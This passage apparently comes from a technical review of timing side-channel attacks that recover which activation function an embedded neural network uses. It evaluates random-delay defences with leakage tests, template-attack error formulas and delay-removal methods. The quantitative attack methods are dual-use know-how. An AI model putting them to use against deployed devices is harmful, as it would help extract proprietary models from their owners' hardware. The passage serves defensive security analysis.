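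That conversion can also leak. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) examined software that adds random noise to published statistics to protect the people in the data. Over more than a million trials, the average time to generate the noise grew steadily with its size. An attacker who times the generator can often guess how large the noise is, though not whether it is positive or negative. The guess sometimes fails because the generator may produce a large number, reject it and return a small one.

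Whether this matters for an activation delay depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker who can measure only the total time gains little, because the time spent generating the number is part of the delay. With an electromagnetic probe, however, an attacker might see the generator running, estimate the delay that follows and subtract it.

### Building the delay loop

Coron and Kizhvatov show the usual way to turn a random number into a delay. The program loads the number and subtracts one in a loop until it reaches zero. If each pass takes three cycles, a single random byte gives a delay of at most 768 cycles, or 0.11 ms at the 7 MHz of the 2023 experiment. The measured average delay of 6.3 ms would need nearly 15,000 passes, so the counter has to be larger than a byte.

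An optimising compiler may delete a loop like this because it does no useful work. Breier and colleagues had turned optimisation off, so they wouldn't have run into this problem. A manufacturer who leaves optimisation on has to mark the counter so that the compiler keeps the loop, and then check that the loop is still there in the compiled program.

The size of each step matters too, because a loop can only lengthen the running time in whole passes. A simpler routine that waits for a random number of whole milliseconds would change only the digits before the decimal point of a time in milliseconds. An undelayed ReLU takes 0.02 ms and a typical sigmoid 0.45 ms, so an attacker could recognize both from times such as 5.02 and 7.45 ms, however random the delay. With a pass of three cycles, an attacker could detect at most a difference of a cycle or two this way, and only with a very precise clock.

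The loop may also be easy to recognise in a recording of the chip's activity. *Efficient Use of Random Delays in Embedded Software* shows three recordings of a chip's power consumption that line up until the delay begins, when the loop appears as a repeating pattern. After the loop, the recordings no longer line up. An attacker who can see where the pattern starts and stops can cut it out and time the activation alone.

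In the 2023 experiment, the measured time included both the activation and its delay, but an attacker with an electromagnetic probe could try to time the two separately. The defence works as designed only if the attacker can't tell the delay from the activation. Tyvodar and colleagues raise a similar concern about padding a program with long runs of instructions that do nothing. Such runs hardly resemble a real computation and could create a recognisable signal, so the team mostly uses dummy arithmetic instead.

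## What leakage tests show

A plot in which the timings look mixed up is weak evidence, so Breier and colleagues also ran a statistical test called Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA). *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* (Goodwill, Jun and colleagues, 2011) proposed TVLA for checking cryptographic devices. The tester only checks whether the measurements depend on the data, without working out how to exploit them. The alternative is to try a series of known attacks on the device, which takes skill and never really ends, because researchers keep inventing new ones.

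The tester collects two groups of measurements. In the most common version, the device processes the same fixed input every time for group A and a new random input every time for group B. The tester then calculates Welch's t:

t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two groups, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of measurements. The denominator estimates how much the difference between the two means would vary by chance. If t is above 4.5 or below −4.5, the device fails. With large groups, a device with no leak fails about 7 times in a million.

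The threshold is strict because testers usually apply TVLA to recordings of power consumption, which contain thousands of points, and calculate t at every point. With that many tests, a false alarm becomes likely even if it is rare at any one point. Goodwill and colleagues therefore also require a second, independent experiment, and fail a device only if t crosses the threshold at the same point and in the same direction both times. A running time is a single number, so false alarms are far less likely, and the strict threshold mostly makes small leaks easier to miss.

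### The 2023 test

Breier and colleagues tested a network for MNIST digits, similar to the one Batina and colleagues had reconstructed. They picked one input at random and timed 5000 inferences with it, then timed 5000 more with a different random input each time. They did this for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh.

For all three functions, t exceeded the threshold of 4.5 without the delays and stayed below it with them. Breier and colleagues concluded that desynchronization can hide the timing leak.

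Each test timed one activation function, either ReLU or one of the other two, on a fixed input and on random inputs. The tests can therefore detect whether running time depends on the input, but not whether it reveals which function ran. Two functions with steady but different running times would both pass, though an attacker could easily tell them apart.

A test for the activation type would compare the timings of two functions. Breier and colleagues don't report such a test, but we can estimate the result from their average delayed times. For the table, we assume 5000 timings of each function and the same standard deviation for both. The text of the 2023 paper implies a standard deviation of 3.16 ms, while the measured times suggest about 1 ms.

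| Functions compared | Difference in means | t if the standard deviation is 1 ms | t if 2 ms | t if 3.16 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU and sigmoid | 0.41 ms | 20.5 | 10.3 | 6.5 |
| ReLU and tanh | 0.50 ms | 25.0 | 12.5 | 7.9 |
| sigmoid and tanh | 0.09 ms | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

ReLU fails the test against both sigmoid and tanh in every column, so the defence that passed the published test would clearly fail this one. Sigmoid and tanh are harder to separate. Their mean times without delays differ by 0.069 ms, and with a standard deviation of 1 ms, t would reach 4.5 only after about 8600 timings of each.

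Newer data support the same conclusion without requiring any guesses about the delay. Tyvodar and colleagues timed 10,000 delayed runs of each activation function in their own version of the defence and published the means and variances. Using these, Welch's formula gives a t of about 38 between ReLU and sigmoid and about 33 between sigmoid and tanh. Their attack used these timing differences to identify the function.

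### How small a leak the test can find

The published test did look for input dependence, so its pass counts for something there. How much it counts for depends on how small a leak the test could have found. With n measurements in each group and roughly equal standard deviations, t reaches 4.5 when the difference between the means is

4.5 × √(2/n) standard deviations

For n = 5000 this is 0.09 standard deviations, or 0.09 ms if the delay's standard deviation is 1 ms. A leak of this size would go undetected about half the time, because t is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, Whitnall and Oswald's study of the international standard built on TVLA, gives a formula for the sample size a test needs. By that formula, a leak has to be about 0.11 standard deviations for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

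The smallest detectable difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of measurements halves it. It is 0.045 standard deviations at 20,000 measurements per group and 0.009 at 500,000.

We can compare this limit with the leak that Breier and colleagues were looking for. In their measurements without delays, tanh took 517 µs on average and 598.5 µs at its slowest. If the fixed input were the slowest one, the two group means would differ by 81.5 µs. In the next table, we repeat this calculation for each function, using the input whose time is furthest from the average. We assume that the timing covers a single activation and that the delay has a standard deviation of 1 ms.

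| Function | Largest possible difference | Expected t with 5000 per group | Measurements per group for t = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.2 µs | 0.01 | about 1 billion |
| sigmoid | 56.5 µs | 2.8 | about 12,700 |
| tanh | 81.5 µs | 4.1 | about 6100 |

Under these assumptions, all three functions would probably pass even with the most revealing fixed input. Passing would be weak evidence that the delays had removed the input dependence, because 5000 measurements per group were too few to detect it. With a standard deviation of 3.16 ms, the expected t values fall by a factor of about three, and the required numbers of measurements rise tenfold.

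The delay hides ReLU's input dependence quite well in practice, because collecting a billion timings at 6.3 ms each would take more than two months for each group. For sigmoid and tanh, however, a patient attacker could easily collect enough timings.

For a moderate level of security in AES, a widely used encryption method, Goodwill and colleagues ask for at least 5000 operations and at least three hours of data collection. If the device doesn't limit how many measurements an attacker can take, the tester should collect as many as time reasonably allows rather than stopping at 5000. In their own trials, three hours was enough for 130,000 recordings on one device and 216,000 on another.

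A delayed tanh takes about 6.8 ms, so three hours would allow about 1.6 million timings, ignoring the time to send inputs. With 800,000 timings in each group, the test could detect a difference of about 7 µs if the standard deviation is 1 ms, or 23 µs if it is 3.16 ms. Sigmoid and tanh could both fail the test by a wide margin, depending on the fixed input.

Breier and colleagues present their results as tests of the activation functions, but they describe timing whole inferences. If their network had the four hidden layers of 200 neurons each that Batina and colleagues used, each inference contained 800 delays. Independent delays with a standard deviation of 1 ms would add up to a standard deviation of about 28 ms, and the smallest detectable difference would be about 2.5 ms per inference. The input-dependent differences would also add up, or partly cancel, depending on the fixed image.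 The paper doesn't give the group means, so we can't calculate how large the leak was. If the timings did cover whole inferences, some of the leak in the unprotected network may have come from multiplications rather than activations.

### What a pass means

A test like this can produce evidence of a leak but can't prove that there isn't one, as Whitnall and Oswald point out about TVLA in general. According to *Rosita++* (2021), a study of automatic leak removal in cryptographic code, a pass means only that the t-test found no leak for the fixed inputs and number of recordings used.

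The choice of fixed input matters because the test compares its running time with the average over random inputs. If tanh took exactly its average time, 517 µs, on the fixed input, the two means would be equal and tanh would probably pass without any added delay, even though its running time varies by 161 µs across inputs. *FreeSBee* (2026), a study of software for compiling constant-time programs, repeats the test with several fixed inputs because some reveal a leak sooner or more clearly than others. Breier and colleagues describe only one fixed input.

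With enough measurements, the t-test will detect even a leak too small for anyone to exploit, so a fail doesn't show that an attack is practical. *SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) lets the tester decide in advance how large a timing difference has to be before it counts. The method flagged KyberSlash, a known timing leak of about 20 clock cycles in encryption software, with the limit set at about one cycle, but not at 100 nanoseconds. It can also use a few early measurements to estimate how many more the tester needs to find a leak of a given size.

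A designer could state the largest acceptable input-dependent timing difference, then collect enough timings to have a good chance of detecting anything larger. This would suit random delays better than a plain pass-or-fail test.

### When the averages match

Welch's t compares only the means of the two groups. If one input always takes 10 µs and another takes 5 µs in half of its runs and 15 µs in the other half, their means are the same, but a few measurements would tell them apart. *A Statistical Side-Channel Risk Model for Timing Variability in Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) therefore pairs Welch's test with others, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions (the fraction of measurements at or below each time).

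For random delays, this weakness matters most when the delay's distribution cuts off abruptly, as a uniform one does. A t-test will eventually detect the difference between two functions' mean times, but the fastest measurements may reveal the function much sooner. With a uniform delay of 0 to 10.95 ms, a t-test between ReLU and sigmoid would need about 2200 timings of each to reach a t-value of 4.5, whereas 100 timings of ReLU with the delay would very probably include one too fast to be a sigmoid.

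Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, propose a test that uses the whole distribution. It is based on the two-sample Anderson–Darling statistic, which in its standard form is

A² = (n_A·n_B / N) × ∫ (F_A − F_B)² / (H(1 − H)) dH

F_A and F_B are the cumulative distributions of the two groups, H is the cumulative distribution of all N measurements, and N = n_A + n_B. The formula sums the squared gaps between F_A and F_B. Dividing by H(1 − H), which is close to zero at both ends, gives extra weight to differences among the smallest and largest measurements. Mikulec and colleagues chose a threshold of 11.18 so that the false-alarm rate would nominally match that of a t-test at a threshold of 4.5.

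They ran the t-test and the Anderson–Darling test on power recordings from an MNIST network that shuffled its multiplications, with up to 25,000 recordings per group. They compared a fixed input with random ones in two experiments, and two fixed inputs with each other in two more. The Anderson–Darling statistic rose further above its threshold than the t-statistic did, and it also flagged points in the recordings that the t-test did not.

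A statistical difference isn't necessarily useful to an attacker, so the researchers also tried to recover a weight's exponent byte, the part of a 32-bit number that sets its rough size. They ran the usual correlation attack at the point in the recordings that each test had singled out, using up to 50,000 recordings. The correct value eventually ranked first at the point chosen with the Anderson–Darling test, but ranked lower at the point chosen with the t-test. The recovered value was 123, which places the weight between 0.0625 and 0.125 in absolute value but doesn't give its sign or exact value.

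These experiments come from the October 2026 version of the paper and did not test random delays. The March version did, using a network that shuffled its multiplications and ran a waiting loop of random length before each one. With 850 recordings per group, the Anderson–Darling statistic crossed its threshold at two points, while the t-statistic stayed below 4.5 throughout.

Two points out of the 120,000 in each recording are weak evidence on their own. At the nominal false-alarm rate used in that version, 3.4 in a million, each test would produce about 0.4 false alarms on average if the points were independent. But A² also went well above its threshold for the other input pairs, so chance is probably not the explanation. The March experiment did not recover any part of a weight.

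Both versions concern power consumption during multiplications, not the running time of an activation. The Anderson–Darling test could also be used to compare the running times of delayed ReLUs and delayed sigmoids, but Mikulec and colleagues didn't do this in either version.

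## An attack that identifies the function despite the delay

A leakage test can show that two groups of timings differ, but an attacker has to work out which function produced them. In May 2026, Tyvodar and colleagues identified the function with a template attack on their own version of the random delay. In this kind of attack, the attacker first measures known cases on a similar device and builds a statistical model of each, called a template. The attacker then measures the target and checks which template fits best.

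Chari, Rao and Rohatgi had already used this method in *Template Attacks* (2002), against a chip that was preparing a secret key for RC4, an encryption algorithm. They built one template for each of ten deliberately similar values of a key byte, using 42 points in the chip's power consumption. With a single new recording, they could then pick the right value 99.3% of the time on average. In *A Deep Learning-Assisted Template Attack Against Dynamic Frequency Scaling Countermeasures* (2025), Galli, Lattari and colleagues combined the method with deep learning to attack chips that vary their clock speed as a form of hiding.

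A running time is one number instead of 42, so a template needs only a mean and a variance. Tyvodar and colleagues collected 10,000 delayed timings of each function, with random inputs between −8 and 8. The table lists the mean (µs) and variance (µs²) of these timings, the undelayed mean and, in the last column, the difference between the two means.

| Function | Mean without delay | Mean with delay | Variance with delay | Average delay added |
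|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.143 | 9.964 | 20.346 | 9.82 |
| sigmoid | 2.63 | 12.380 | 20.575 | 9.75 |
| tanh | 4.80 | 14.520 | 20.645 | 9.72 |

### Scoring the timings

The attacker next times the unknown function n times and gives each candidate function c a score:

score(c) = −Σ [ln σ_c² + (tᵢ − μ_c)² / σ_c²]

Here μ_c and σ_c² are the candidate's mean and variance from the table, and the sum runs over the timings t₁, …, tₙ. The first term lowers the score of a candidate with a large variance, but it has little effect here because the three variances are nearly equal. The second term grows as a timing moves away from the candidate's mean. The best guess is the candidate with the highest score, which is the one closest to zero.

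Suppose the attacker measures 9, 19 and 16 µs. These timings are invented, but the templates are the published ones.

| After the timing of | ReLU | sigmoid | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 µs | −3.06 | −3.58 | −4.50 |
| 19 µs | −10.08 | −8.73 | −8.50 |
| 16 µs | −14.89 | −12.39 | −11.64 |

ReLU has the best score after the first timing because 9 µs is closest to its mean. The second timing is far more typical of tanh, which then has the best score by a narrow margin, and the third widens that margin. Half the difference between two functions' scores is the logarithm of how many times more likely the timings are under one than under the other. After three timings, the data are about 1.5 times as likely under tanh as under sigmoid, and about 5 times as likely under tanh as under ReLU. This is weak evidence for tanh, but every further timing adds to the evidence.

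Tyvodar and colleagues ran the attack with each of the three functions as the unknown one. Each time, the correct function's score separated from the other two after about 2000 measurements.

### Why the averages stay apart

The random delay is the same on average for every activation function, so the gaps between their mean timings remain. In 2023 measurements by Breier and colleagues, the gap between ReLU and sigmoid was 2.49 µs without the delay and 2.42 µs with it, and the gap between sigmoid and tanh went from 2.17 to 2.14 µs. With 10,000 timings per function, chance alone would shift these gaps by about 0.06 µs.

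The delay widens the spread of each function's timings, but an attacker can reduce the effect of the spread by averaging, which is nearly all the attack does. If two templates have the same variance, the one whose mean is closer to the average of the timings gets the better score. The attacker can therefore replace the formula with two cut-offs halfway between the means. An average below 11.17 µs indicates ReLU, one above 13.45 µs indicates tanh, and anything in between indicates sigmoid. The three invented timings average 14.67 µs, which again indicates tanh.

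### How often the attacker is wrong

This simpler rule makes it possible to calculate the attacker's error. Take two functions that are equally likely beforehand, and let σ be the standard deviation of the delay. The average of k independent timings has a standard deviation of σ/√k. The attacker picks the wrong function when this average strays past the halfway point, which is half the gap between the means away. Measured in standard deviations of the average, that distance is

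(gap / 2) / (σ / √k) = d√k / 2

where d is the separation, the gap divided by σ. The chance of an error is therefore

P(error) = Q(d√k / 2)

Q(x) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies more than x standard deviations above its mean. For example, Q(0) is 50%, Q(1) is about 16% and Q(2.33) is about 1%. Chari and colleagues give an equivalent formula for any two templates with the same noise, and no other rule makes fewer errors if the noise is normal.

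With the 2026 templates, d is 0.53 for ReLU and sigmoid, 0.47 for sigmoid and tanh, and 1.01 for ReLU and tanh. The next table gives the formula's prediction for each pair.

| Functions | Error after 1 timing | Timings for 1% error | Timings for 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU and sigmoid | 39% | 76 | 134 |
| sigmoid and tanh | 41% | 98 | 172 |
| ReLU and tanh | 31% | 22 | 38 |

About 100 timings should therefore bring the error for any pair below 1%. The three-way choice is slightly harder when the true function is sigmoid, because the attacker can err in both directions, but the error is still about 1.3% after 100 timings.

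This is far fewer than the 2000 measurements that Tyvodar and colleagues report. By the formula, an attacker with 2000 timings would confuse sigmoid and tanh less than once in 10²⁵ attempts. An error rate of 1% with 2000 timings would require a d of about 0.10, less than a quarter of the value calculated from the published means and variances.

The most likely explanation is that the two numbers measure different things. Tyvodar and colleagues plotted the scores and reported when the curves separated, rather than repeating the attack many times and counting how often the leading function was wrong. Each timing lowers the correct function's score by about 4 on average, and its nearest rival's by about 4.2. After 100 timings the scores would be roughly −402 and −425. That gap is statistically decisive, since it makes the timings tens of thousands of times as likely under the correct function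 as under its rival. But it would be hard to see on a graph that extends to −8000, the level the curves reach after 2000 timings.

The delays may also have been less random than the formula assumes. If a poor random number generator made consecutive delays similar, each new timing would add less information, so the attacker would need more timings. The shape of the delay distribution is a less likely cause, because the average of 100 independent delays is close to normal for most shapes. Anyone with the timings could settle this by running the attack on many separate batches of 100 and counting the errors.

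### What a wider delay buys

Solving the formula for k shows how the attacker's work depends on the delay. For a target error p,

k = (2x·σ / gap)², where Q(x) = p

The number of timings the attacker needs grows with the square of the delay's standard deviation, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples that number.

Cryptographers have known this since the first work on timing attacks. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) gives the example of an encryption routine whose times have a standard deviation of 10 ms and which an attacker can break with 1000 measurements. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second makes the noise 100 times larger, so the attacker needs about 10 million measurements. Kocher thought most attackers couldn't collect so many, but that cryptographers would not usually consider this margin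 adequate. The average delay would also have to be several seconds.

The same trade-off applies to activation functions. The next table shows how long an attacker would need to tell sigmoid from tanh with a 1% error as the 2026 delay grows and the ratio between its average and standard deviation stays the same. The times include only the delayed activations.

| Standard deviation | Average delay | Timings needed | Total time |
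|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 µs | 9.8 µs | about 100 | 1.3 ms |
| 45 µs | 98 µs | about 10,000 | 1 second |
| 0.45 ms | 0.98 ms | about 1 million | 16 minutes |
| 4.5 ms | 9.8 ms | about 100 million | 11 days |

From one row to the next, the delay grows tenfold and the attacker's total time grows a thousandfold, because the attacker needs a hundred times as many timings and each takes ten times as long. This favours the defender, but the attack takes so little time at the shortest delay that only a very long delay would deter an attacker. In the last row, the delay for each activation is about 2000 times as long as an undelayed tanh takes to run.

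The square law also holds only for an attacker who averages measurements. *Re: Timing Cryptanalysis Attack* (1995), a message on a cryptography mailing list, describes taking the fastest of many measurements as the true running time instead. This is even easier if the attacker knows how the program distributes its delays.

The method works best when very short delays are common, as they are with a uniform distribution. If a uniform delay had the same standard deviation as the 2026 delay (4.5 µs), and sigmoid always took its average running time, an attacker watching for a timing too fast to be sigmoid would need about 27 timings to recognise ReLU with 99% probability. Averaging would need 76. With a spread ten times wider, the two methods would need about 290 and 7600, because the number of timings needed grows in proportion to the spread for this method and to its square for averaging.

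A bell-shaped delay centred far above zero gives better protection. Even so, in the 2023 study the fastest delayed timings of the three functions were in the right order, though chance alone would produce this order one time in six.

### How far the result reaches

The delay still gives some protection against this attack. One timing is enough to recognise ReLU without the delay, but if the delay is roughly normal, the cut-offs identify the right function from one timing only 47% of the time on average, compared with 33% for a blind guess. Sigmoid is the hardest to identify, because its timings fall between the two cut-offs only about 20% of the time.

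The 2026 delay was also weaker than the original, relative to the differences it had to hide. Its standard deviation was about the same as the gap between ReLU and tanh. In the 2023 design, the standard deviation was about twice that gap if one goes by the measured times, and six times if one goes by the stated variance. Applying the error formula to the 2023 gaps gives these numbers of timings for a 1% error:

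| Functions | Standard deviation of 1 ms (estimated from the timings) | Standard deviation of 3.16 ms (stated) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and tanh | 88 | 880 |
| ReLU and sigmoid | 120 | 1200 |
| sigmoid and tanh | 4600 | 46,000 |

Separating sigmoid from tanh would take much more work than in the 2026 experiment, mainly because the two functions ran at more similar speeds in the 2023 software. But at about 6.8 ms per delayed activation, even 46,000 timings take only about five minutes. A re-implementation with other parameters can't show exactly how much work it would take to attack the original, but nothing in the original design stops the same method from working.

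Tyvodar and colleagues tested only three functions, and the number of timings needed for a full identification depends on the two candidates that are hardest to tell apart. Over inputs from −500 to 500, their undelayed sigmoid and tanh differed by just 0.05 µs on average. An attacker limited to such inputs would need about 180,000 timings to separate them behind the same delay. An attacker who can choose inputs would need fewer by picking those where the functions' timings differ most, and Kocher made a similar suggestion for encryption keys. In a neural network, though, the attacker can control the input to the activation function only by already knowing the weights before it.

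They also timed each function on its own, using the processor's cycle counter. An outside attacker would have some measurement error, but errors much smaller than the delay make little difference. An error with a standard deviation of 1 µs would raise the number of timings needed by only about 5%. Not being able to tell where the activation starts and stops would be a bigger problem for the attacker.

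### The reference device

Template attacks require an identical device that the attacker can program. Chari and colleagues call this requirement the weakness of such attacks, though they add that attackers often have such a device. Tyvodar and colleagues attacked activation functions on a standard development board, so the processor is easy to obtain. They report no second board, so their templates probably came from the same device they attacked. If the clocks of two boards differed by 1%, the delayed averages would shift by about 0.14 µs, much less than the 1.07 µs between tanh's mean and the cut-off for sigmoid.

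Copying the software is harder, because the attacker needs the same maths library and the same average delay. If the target's average delay were 1.2 µs shorter than the reference device's, a tanh would look like a sigmoid, and more measurements would only make the attacker more confident in the wrong answer. A manufacturer could exploit this by giving every device its own secret average delay, varying by 20% or 30%, though none of these studies tested this.

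An attacker who doesn't know the average delay could compare timings taken on the same device, since a fixed offset cancels out. For instance, two layers with clearly different average timings must use different functions. The attacker could also compare two inputs to the same function. In the 2023 data, the fastest and slowest groups of tanh timings were 0.15 ms apart, while ReLU's times barely changed. If the delay has a standard deviation of 1 ms, the attacker would need about 1900 timings of each of two well-chosen inputs to distinguish tanh from ReLU with a 1% error rate.

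Chari and colleagues suggest randomising the computation and preventing attackers from controlling the randomness on their own device. This would not help against the timing attack, because Tyvodar and colleagues built their templates with the random delay running, and 10,000 timings were enough to average it out.

### Limiting the number of queries

A device could counter an attack that needs many timings by limiting how many the attacker can collect. With the 2026 delay, the device could allow at most eight timings if the attacker is to be wrong at least a quarter of the time between sigmoid and tanh, and only one for ReLU and tanh. The limit would not restrict profiling, because the attacker takes those measurements on another device.

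A cryptographic device can limit how many times each key is used and change keys regularly, so that measurements of the old key are of little use against the new one. A neural network keeps the same activation functions for as long as it is in use, and changing them normally means retraining it. A fitness tracker that classifies movement once a second would produce 2000 inferences in 33 minutes of normal use, so a lifetime limit low enough to hinder the attack would make the product useless. The attacker can also buy several copies and pool the timings. Limiting the rate of queries would only slow the attacker down.

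One query can also yield many timings. The digit-reading network that Batina and colleagues reconstructed has 200 neurons in each hidden layer, all with the same activation function. An attacker whose probe can time each activation separately, including its delay, gets 200 timings of that function from one inference. With the 2026 delay, 200 timings would be enough to tell sigmoid from tanh with an error of about 0.04%. An attacker who can time only the whole inference gets one timing per query, which includes the sum of all the neurons' random delays.

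## Delays added up over many operations

How well random delays protect a whole inference depends on how much their sum varies from run to run. Designers of encryption software have long worked with such sums, but they add the delays for a different reason, and only part of their experience applies to activation functions.

### What the delays do in encryption software

The usual power attack on an encryption chip resembles the correlation method for recovering weights, except that it recovers part of the key instead of a weight. A random delay changes when the chip uses that part of the key, so most recordings show something else at the point the attacker examines.

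Coron and Kizhvatov assume that the attacker knows when each run starts and ends, so the total running time isn't secret. Tyvodar and colleagues note that random delays and similar hiding methods are well established, but mostly against attacks that use power consumption and electromagnetic signals.

Encryption software typically contains many short delays. Two long delays, at the start and end of the run, would shift every operation just as far, but an attacker could undo the shift by aligning the recordings. In *Efficient Use of Random Delays in Embedded Software*, Tunstall and Benoit describe the common practice of putting a small delay between all the steps of every encryption round. They call this a mild countermeasure, which can't prevent an attack but can make it too slow to be practical.

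### Why a sum of delays varies so little

Suppose a program adds m independent delays, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average total is mμ. To find the variance of the total, take its deviation from the average, which is the sum of the m individual deviations, and square it. The result contains m squared deviations, which average σ² each, and m(m − 1) products of two different deviations, which average zero because the delays are independent. Therefore

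variance of the total = mσ²

standard deviation of the total = √m·σ

A hundred delays take 100 times as long as one on average, but their total varies only 10 times as much, because long and short delays largely cancel out. The total also approaches a normal distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual delays.

Coron and Kizhvatov measure a method's efficiency by dividing the standard deviation of the total delay by its mean, which gives the variation gained per unit of added time. For delays drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum, this ratio is 58% with one delay, 18% with ten and 6% with a hundred.

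Tunstall and Benoit tried to increase the ratio of the standard deviation to the average by changing the distribution of the individual delays. They made the shortest and longest delays the most common to increase the spread, and favoured the short ones to reduce the average. The program stores the distribution as a table of 512 or 1024 delays and uses a random number to pick an entry. With one 512-entry table, the average delay was 19.7% lower than with uniform delays, and the standard deviation was 32.5% higher. These percentages are the same however many delays the program adds, so the ratio is about 1.65 times that of uniform delays but still shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of delays.

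This table gives a delay of zero 27 times in 512, or 5.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a uniform delay from 0 to 255. Tunstall and Benoit accept this drawback because someone attacking encryption software rarely faces one delay alone. But an attacker who can time single activation functions faces one delay at a time, and would see the undelayed duration about once in 19 measurements.

### Delays that rise and fall together

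In 2009 Coron and Kizhvatov found a way around the square root. Their method, Floating Mean, makes all the delays in a run depend on one shared random number:

1. The designer fixes the longest delay a and a smaller number b.
2. At the start of each run, the program draws a base value c between 0 and a − b.
3. Each delay in that run is c plus a new random number between 0 and b.

In their experiment, a was 18 and b was 3, counted in passes through a waiting loop. In a run with c = 2, every delay lasts 2 to 5 passes, and in a run with c = 14, every delay lasts 14 to 17. The delays no longer cancel out within a run. For N delays,

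variance of the total = N² × variance of c + N × variance of the individual part

The first term grows with the square of N, so the standard deviation grows almost in proportion to N, as the mean does. With 32 delays and three clock cycles per pass, the formula gives a standard deviation of 443 cycles, close to the 442 that Coron and Kizhvatov estimated for their implementation.

One experiment tested three kinds of delay in AES software on an 8-bit microcontroller. The attacks targeted an operation that came after 32 delays and did not realign the recordings. The delays were kept short so that the attacks would succeed with a manageable number of recordings.

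| Method | Average total delay (cycles) | Standard deviation (cycles) | Recordings needed for one key byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delays | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Uniform | 720 | 79 | 2500 |
| Tunstall and Benoit's table | 860 | 129 | 7000 |
| Floating Mean | 862 | 442 | 45,000 |

An attack on Floating Mean needed six times as many recordings as one on Tunstall and Benoit's table, for almost the same delay. The uniform delays were somewhat shorter on average because the chip could efficiently generate random numbers only in certain ranges, so comparing them with the other delays is slightly unfair to them.

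A year later, Coron and Kizhvatov reported in *Analysis and Improvement of the Random Delay Countermeasure of CHES 2009* that their method was weaker than they had claimed. With a = 18 and b = 3, there are only 16 possible base values. Raising the base value by one adds 32 passes to the total, while the total for a given base value has a standard deviation of only 6.3 passes. The totals therefore bunch into 16 separate peaks, and an attacker can concentrate on those.

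The improved version draws the base value in eighths of a pass and rounds each delay down to a whole pass after adding its random part. The peaks are then only 4 passes apart and merge almost completely. The average delay is nearly the same, but the most likely total is half as likely as before.

They also replaced their measure of efficiency, because a large standard deviation doesn't guarantee good protection. If a delay is always either very short or very long, with equal probability, its standard deviation is as large as the range allows. The attacker still finds the operation at one of two places, so the signal is only halved. Their new measure is

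E = 1 / (2p̂μ)

where p̂ is the probability of the most likely total delay and μ is the average total. A total spread evenly from zero upwards gives E = 1, the best possible score. Uniform delays scored 0.048, Tunstall and Benoit's table 0.063, Floating Mean 0.145 and the improved version 0.259.

Without realignment, the number of recordings an attack needs should grow with 1/p̂². By this rule, attacking Floating Mean should take 13 times as many recordings as attacking uniform delays, while an estimate based on the standard deviations gives about 31 times as many. The measured factor was 18. For the improved version, Coron and Kizhvatov predicted that an attack would need around 160,000 recordings, and their attack failed with 150,000. This is consistent with the prediction but doesn't show how many recordings a successful attack would need.

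### Removing the delays

All these figures are for an attacker who leaves the delays in the recordings. In *Efficient Removal of Random Delays from Embedded Software Implementations*, Durvaux, Renauld and colleagues (2012) removed the delays from recordings of their own implementation of Coron and Kizhvatov's countermeasure on a similar chip. Their attack then needed about 100 recordings, roughly the same number as without any delays.

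Their method uses a hidden Markov model, which describes a process that moves between states an observer can't see directly. Here each state is one clock cycle at a particular place in the program, and the observation is the power consumed in that cycle. The model had about 6000 states, most with only one possible next state because the program always executes the same instruction next. The exception is the waiting loop, where the program may repeat the loop or exit.

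The attacker first learns what each type of instruction looks like in a recording. Durvaux and colleagues built templates for this on a training device with fixed delays. Because many instructions recur throughout the program, 26 templates cover all 6000 states of the model. The standard Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable path through the program given the whole recording, and the attacker can cut out the cycles that belong to the waiting loops. This took less than ten minutes per recording.

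The method tolerates a lot of noise because it uses the whole path. Templates applied to single cycles identified the right instruction only 29% of the time, yet the algorithm removed nearly all the delays correctly. With more than ten times as much noise, the templates were right 8% of the time, but the algorithm still found the correct length of 95% of the delays. The algorithm failed when the researchers doubled that noise, though at that level even an attack on the unprotected program needed more than 10,000 recordings.

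Durvaux and colleagues also tried to do without the training device. The program always begins with 40 known cycles, which gave them rough templates for 12 of the 26 types. They ran the algorithm, used its output to improve the templates, and repeated these steps up to ten times on the same recording. At the chip's normal noise level, this method identified every delay length.

When random instructions replaced the waiting loop in simulated recordings, the algorithm could not always tell which dummy instructions had run, but it still found the real encryption steps. A designer could run every step several times, once on real data and otherwise on dummy data, to make the copies indistinguishable. Durvaux and colleagues thought this would add a lot of computation for little security, since the attacker could add up the signals from all the copies.

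Later attacks use neural networks to find the real operations. *A Deep-Learning Technique to Locate Cryptographic Operations in Side-Channel Traces* (2024) does this for devices with random delays. In *Breaking Probabilistic Side-Channel Defenses*, Eskandarpour, Soltani and Jannati (2026) attack DES, an older encryption standard, with dummy operations inserted at random. They train a classifier on an identical device with the dummies switched off. It then scores short stretches of each protected recording and discards those that probably contain no real operations. An ordinary correlation attack's accuracy fell from 95.2% without dummies to 42.8% with a dummy probability of 0.6. The filtered attack stayed above 96%.

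These percentages need confirmation. The manuscript describes a single recording as enough for training in one place but gives a training set of 500 in another, and it still contains a drafting note about adding averages and variation across runs.

None of these attacks targeted a neural network, but delays around activation functions look easier to remove than those in encryption software. In Coron and Kizhvatov's Floating Mean experiment, a single delay averaged about 27 cycles. Breier and colleagues measured an average delay of 6.3 ms at 7 MHz, or about 44,000 cycles, and a waiting loop that long would be easier to spot in a recording. The attacker also wouldn't have to cut it out very precisely, because the undelayed ReLU and sigmoid differ by about 3,000 cycles.

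### One layer as a sum of delays

An attacker without a probe can't remove the delays, but in a wide layer, adding up many of them averages out much of their randomness. The following figures are calculated from Breier and colleagues' measurements and are not results they reported.

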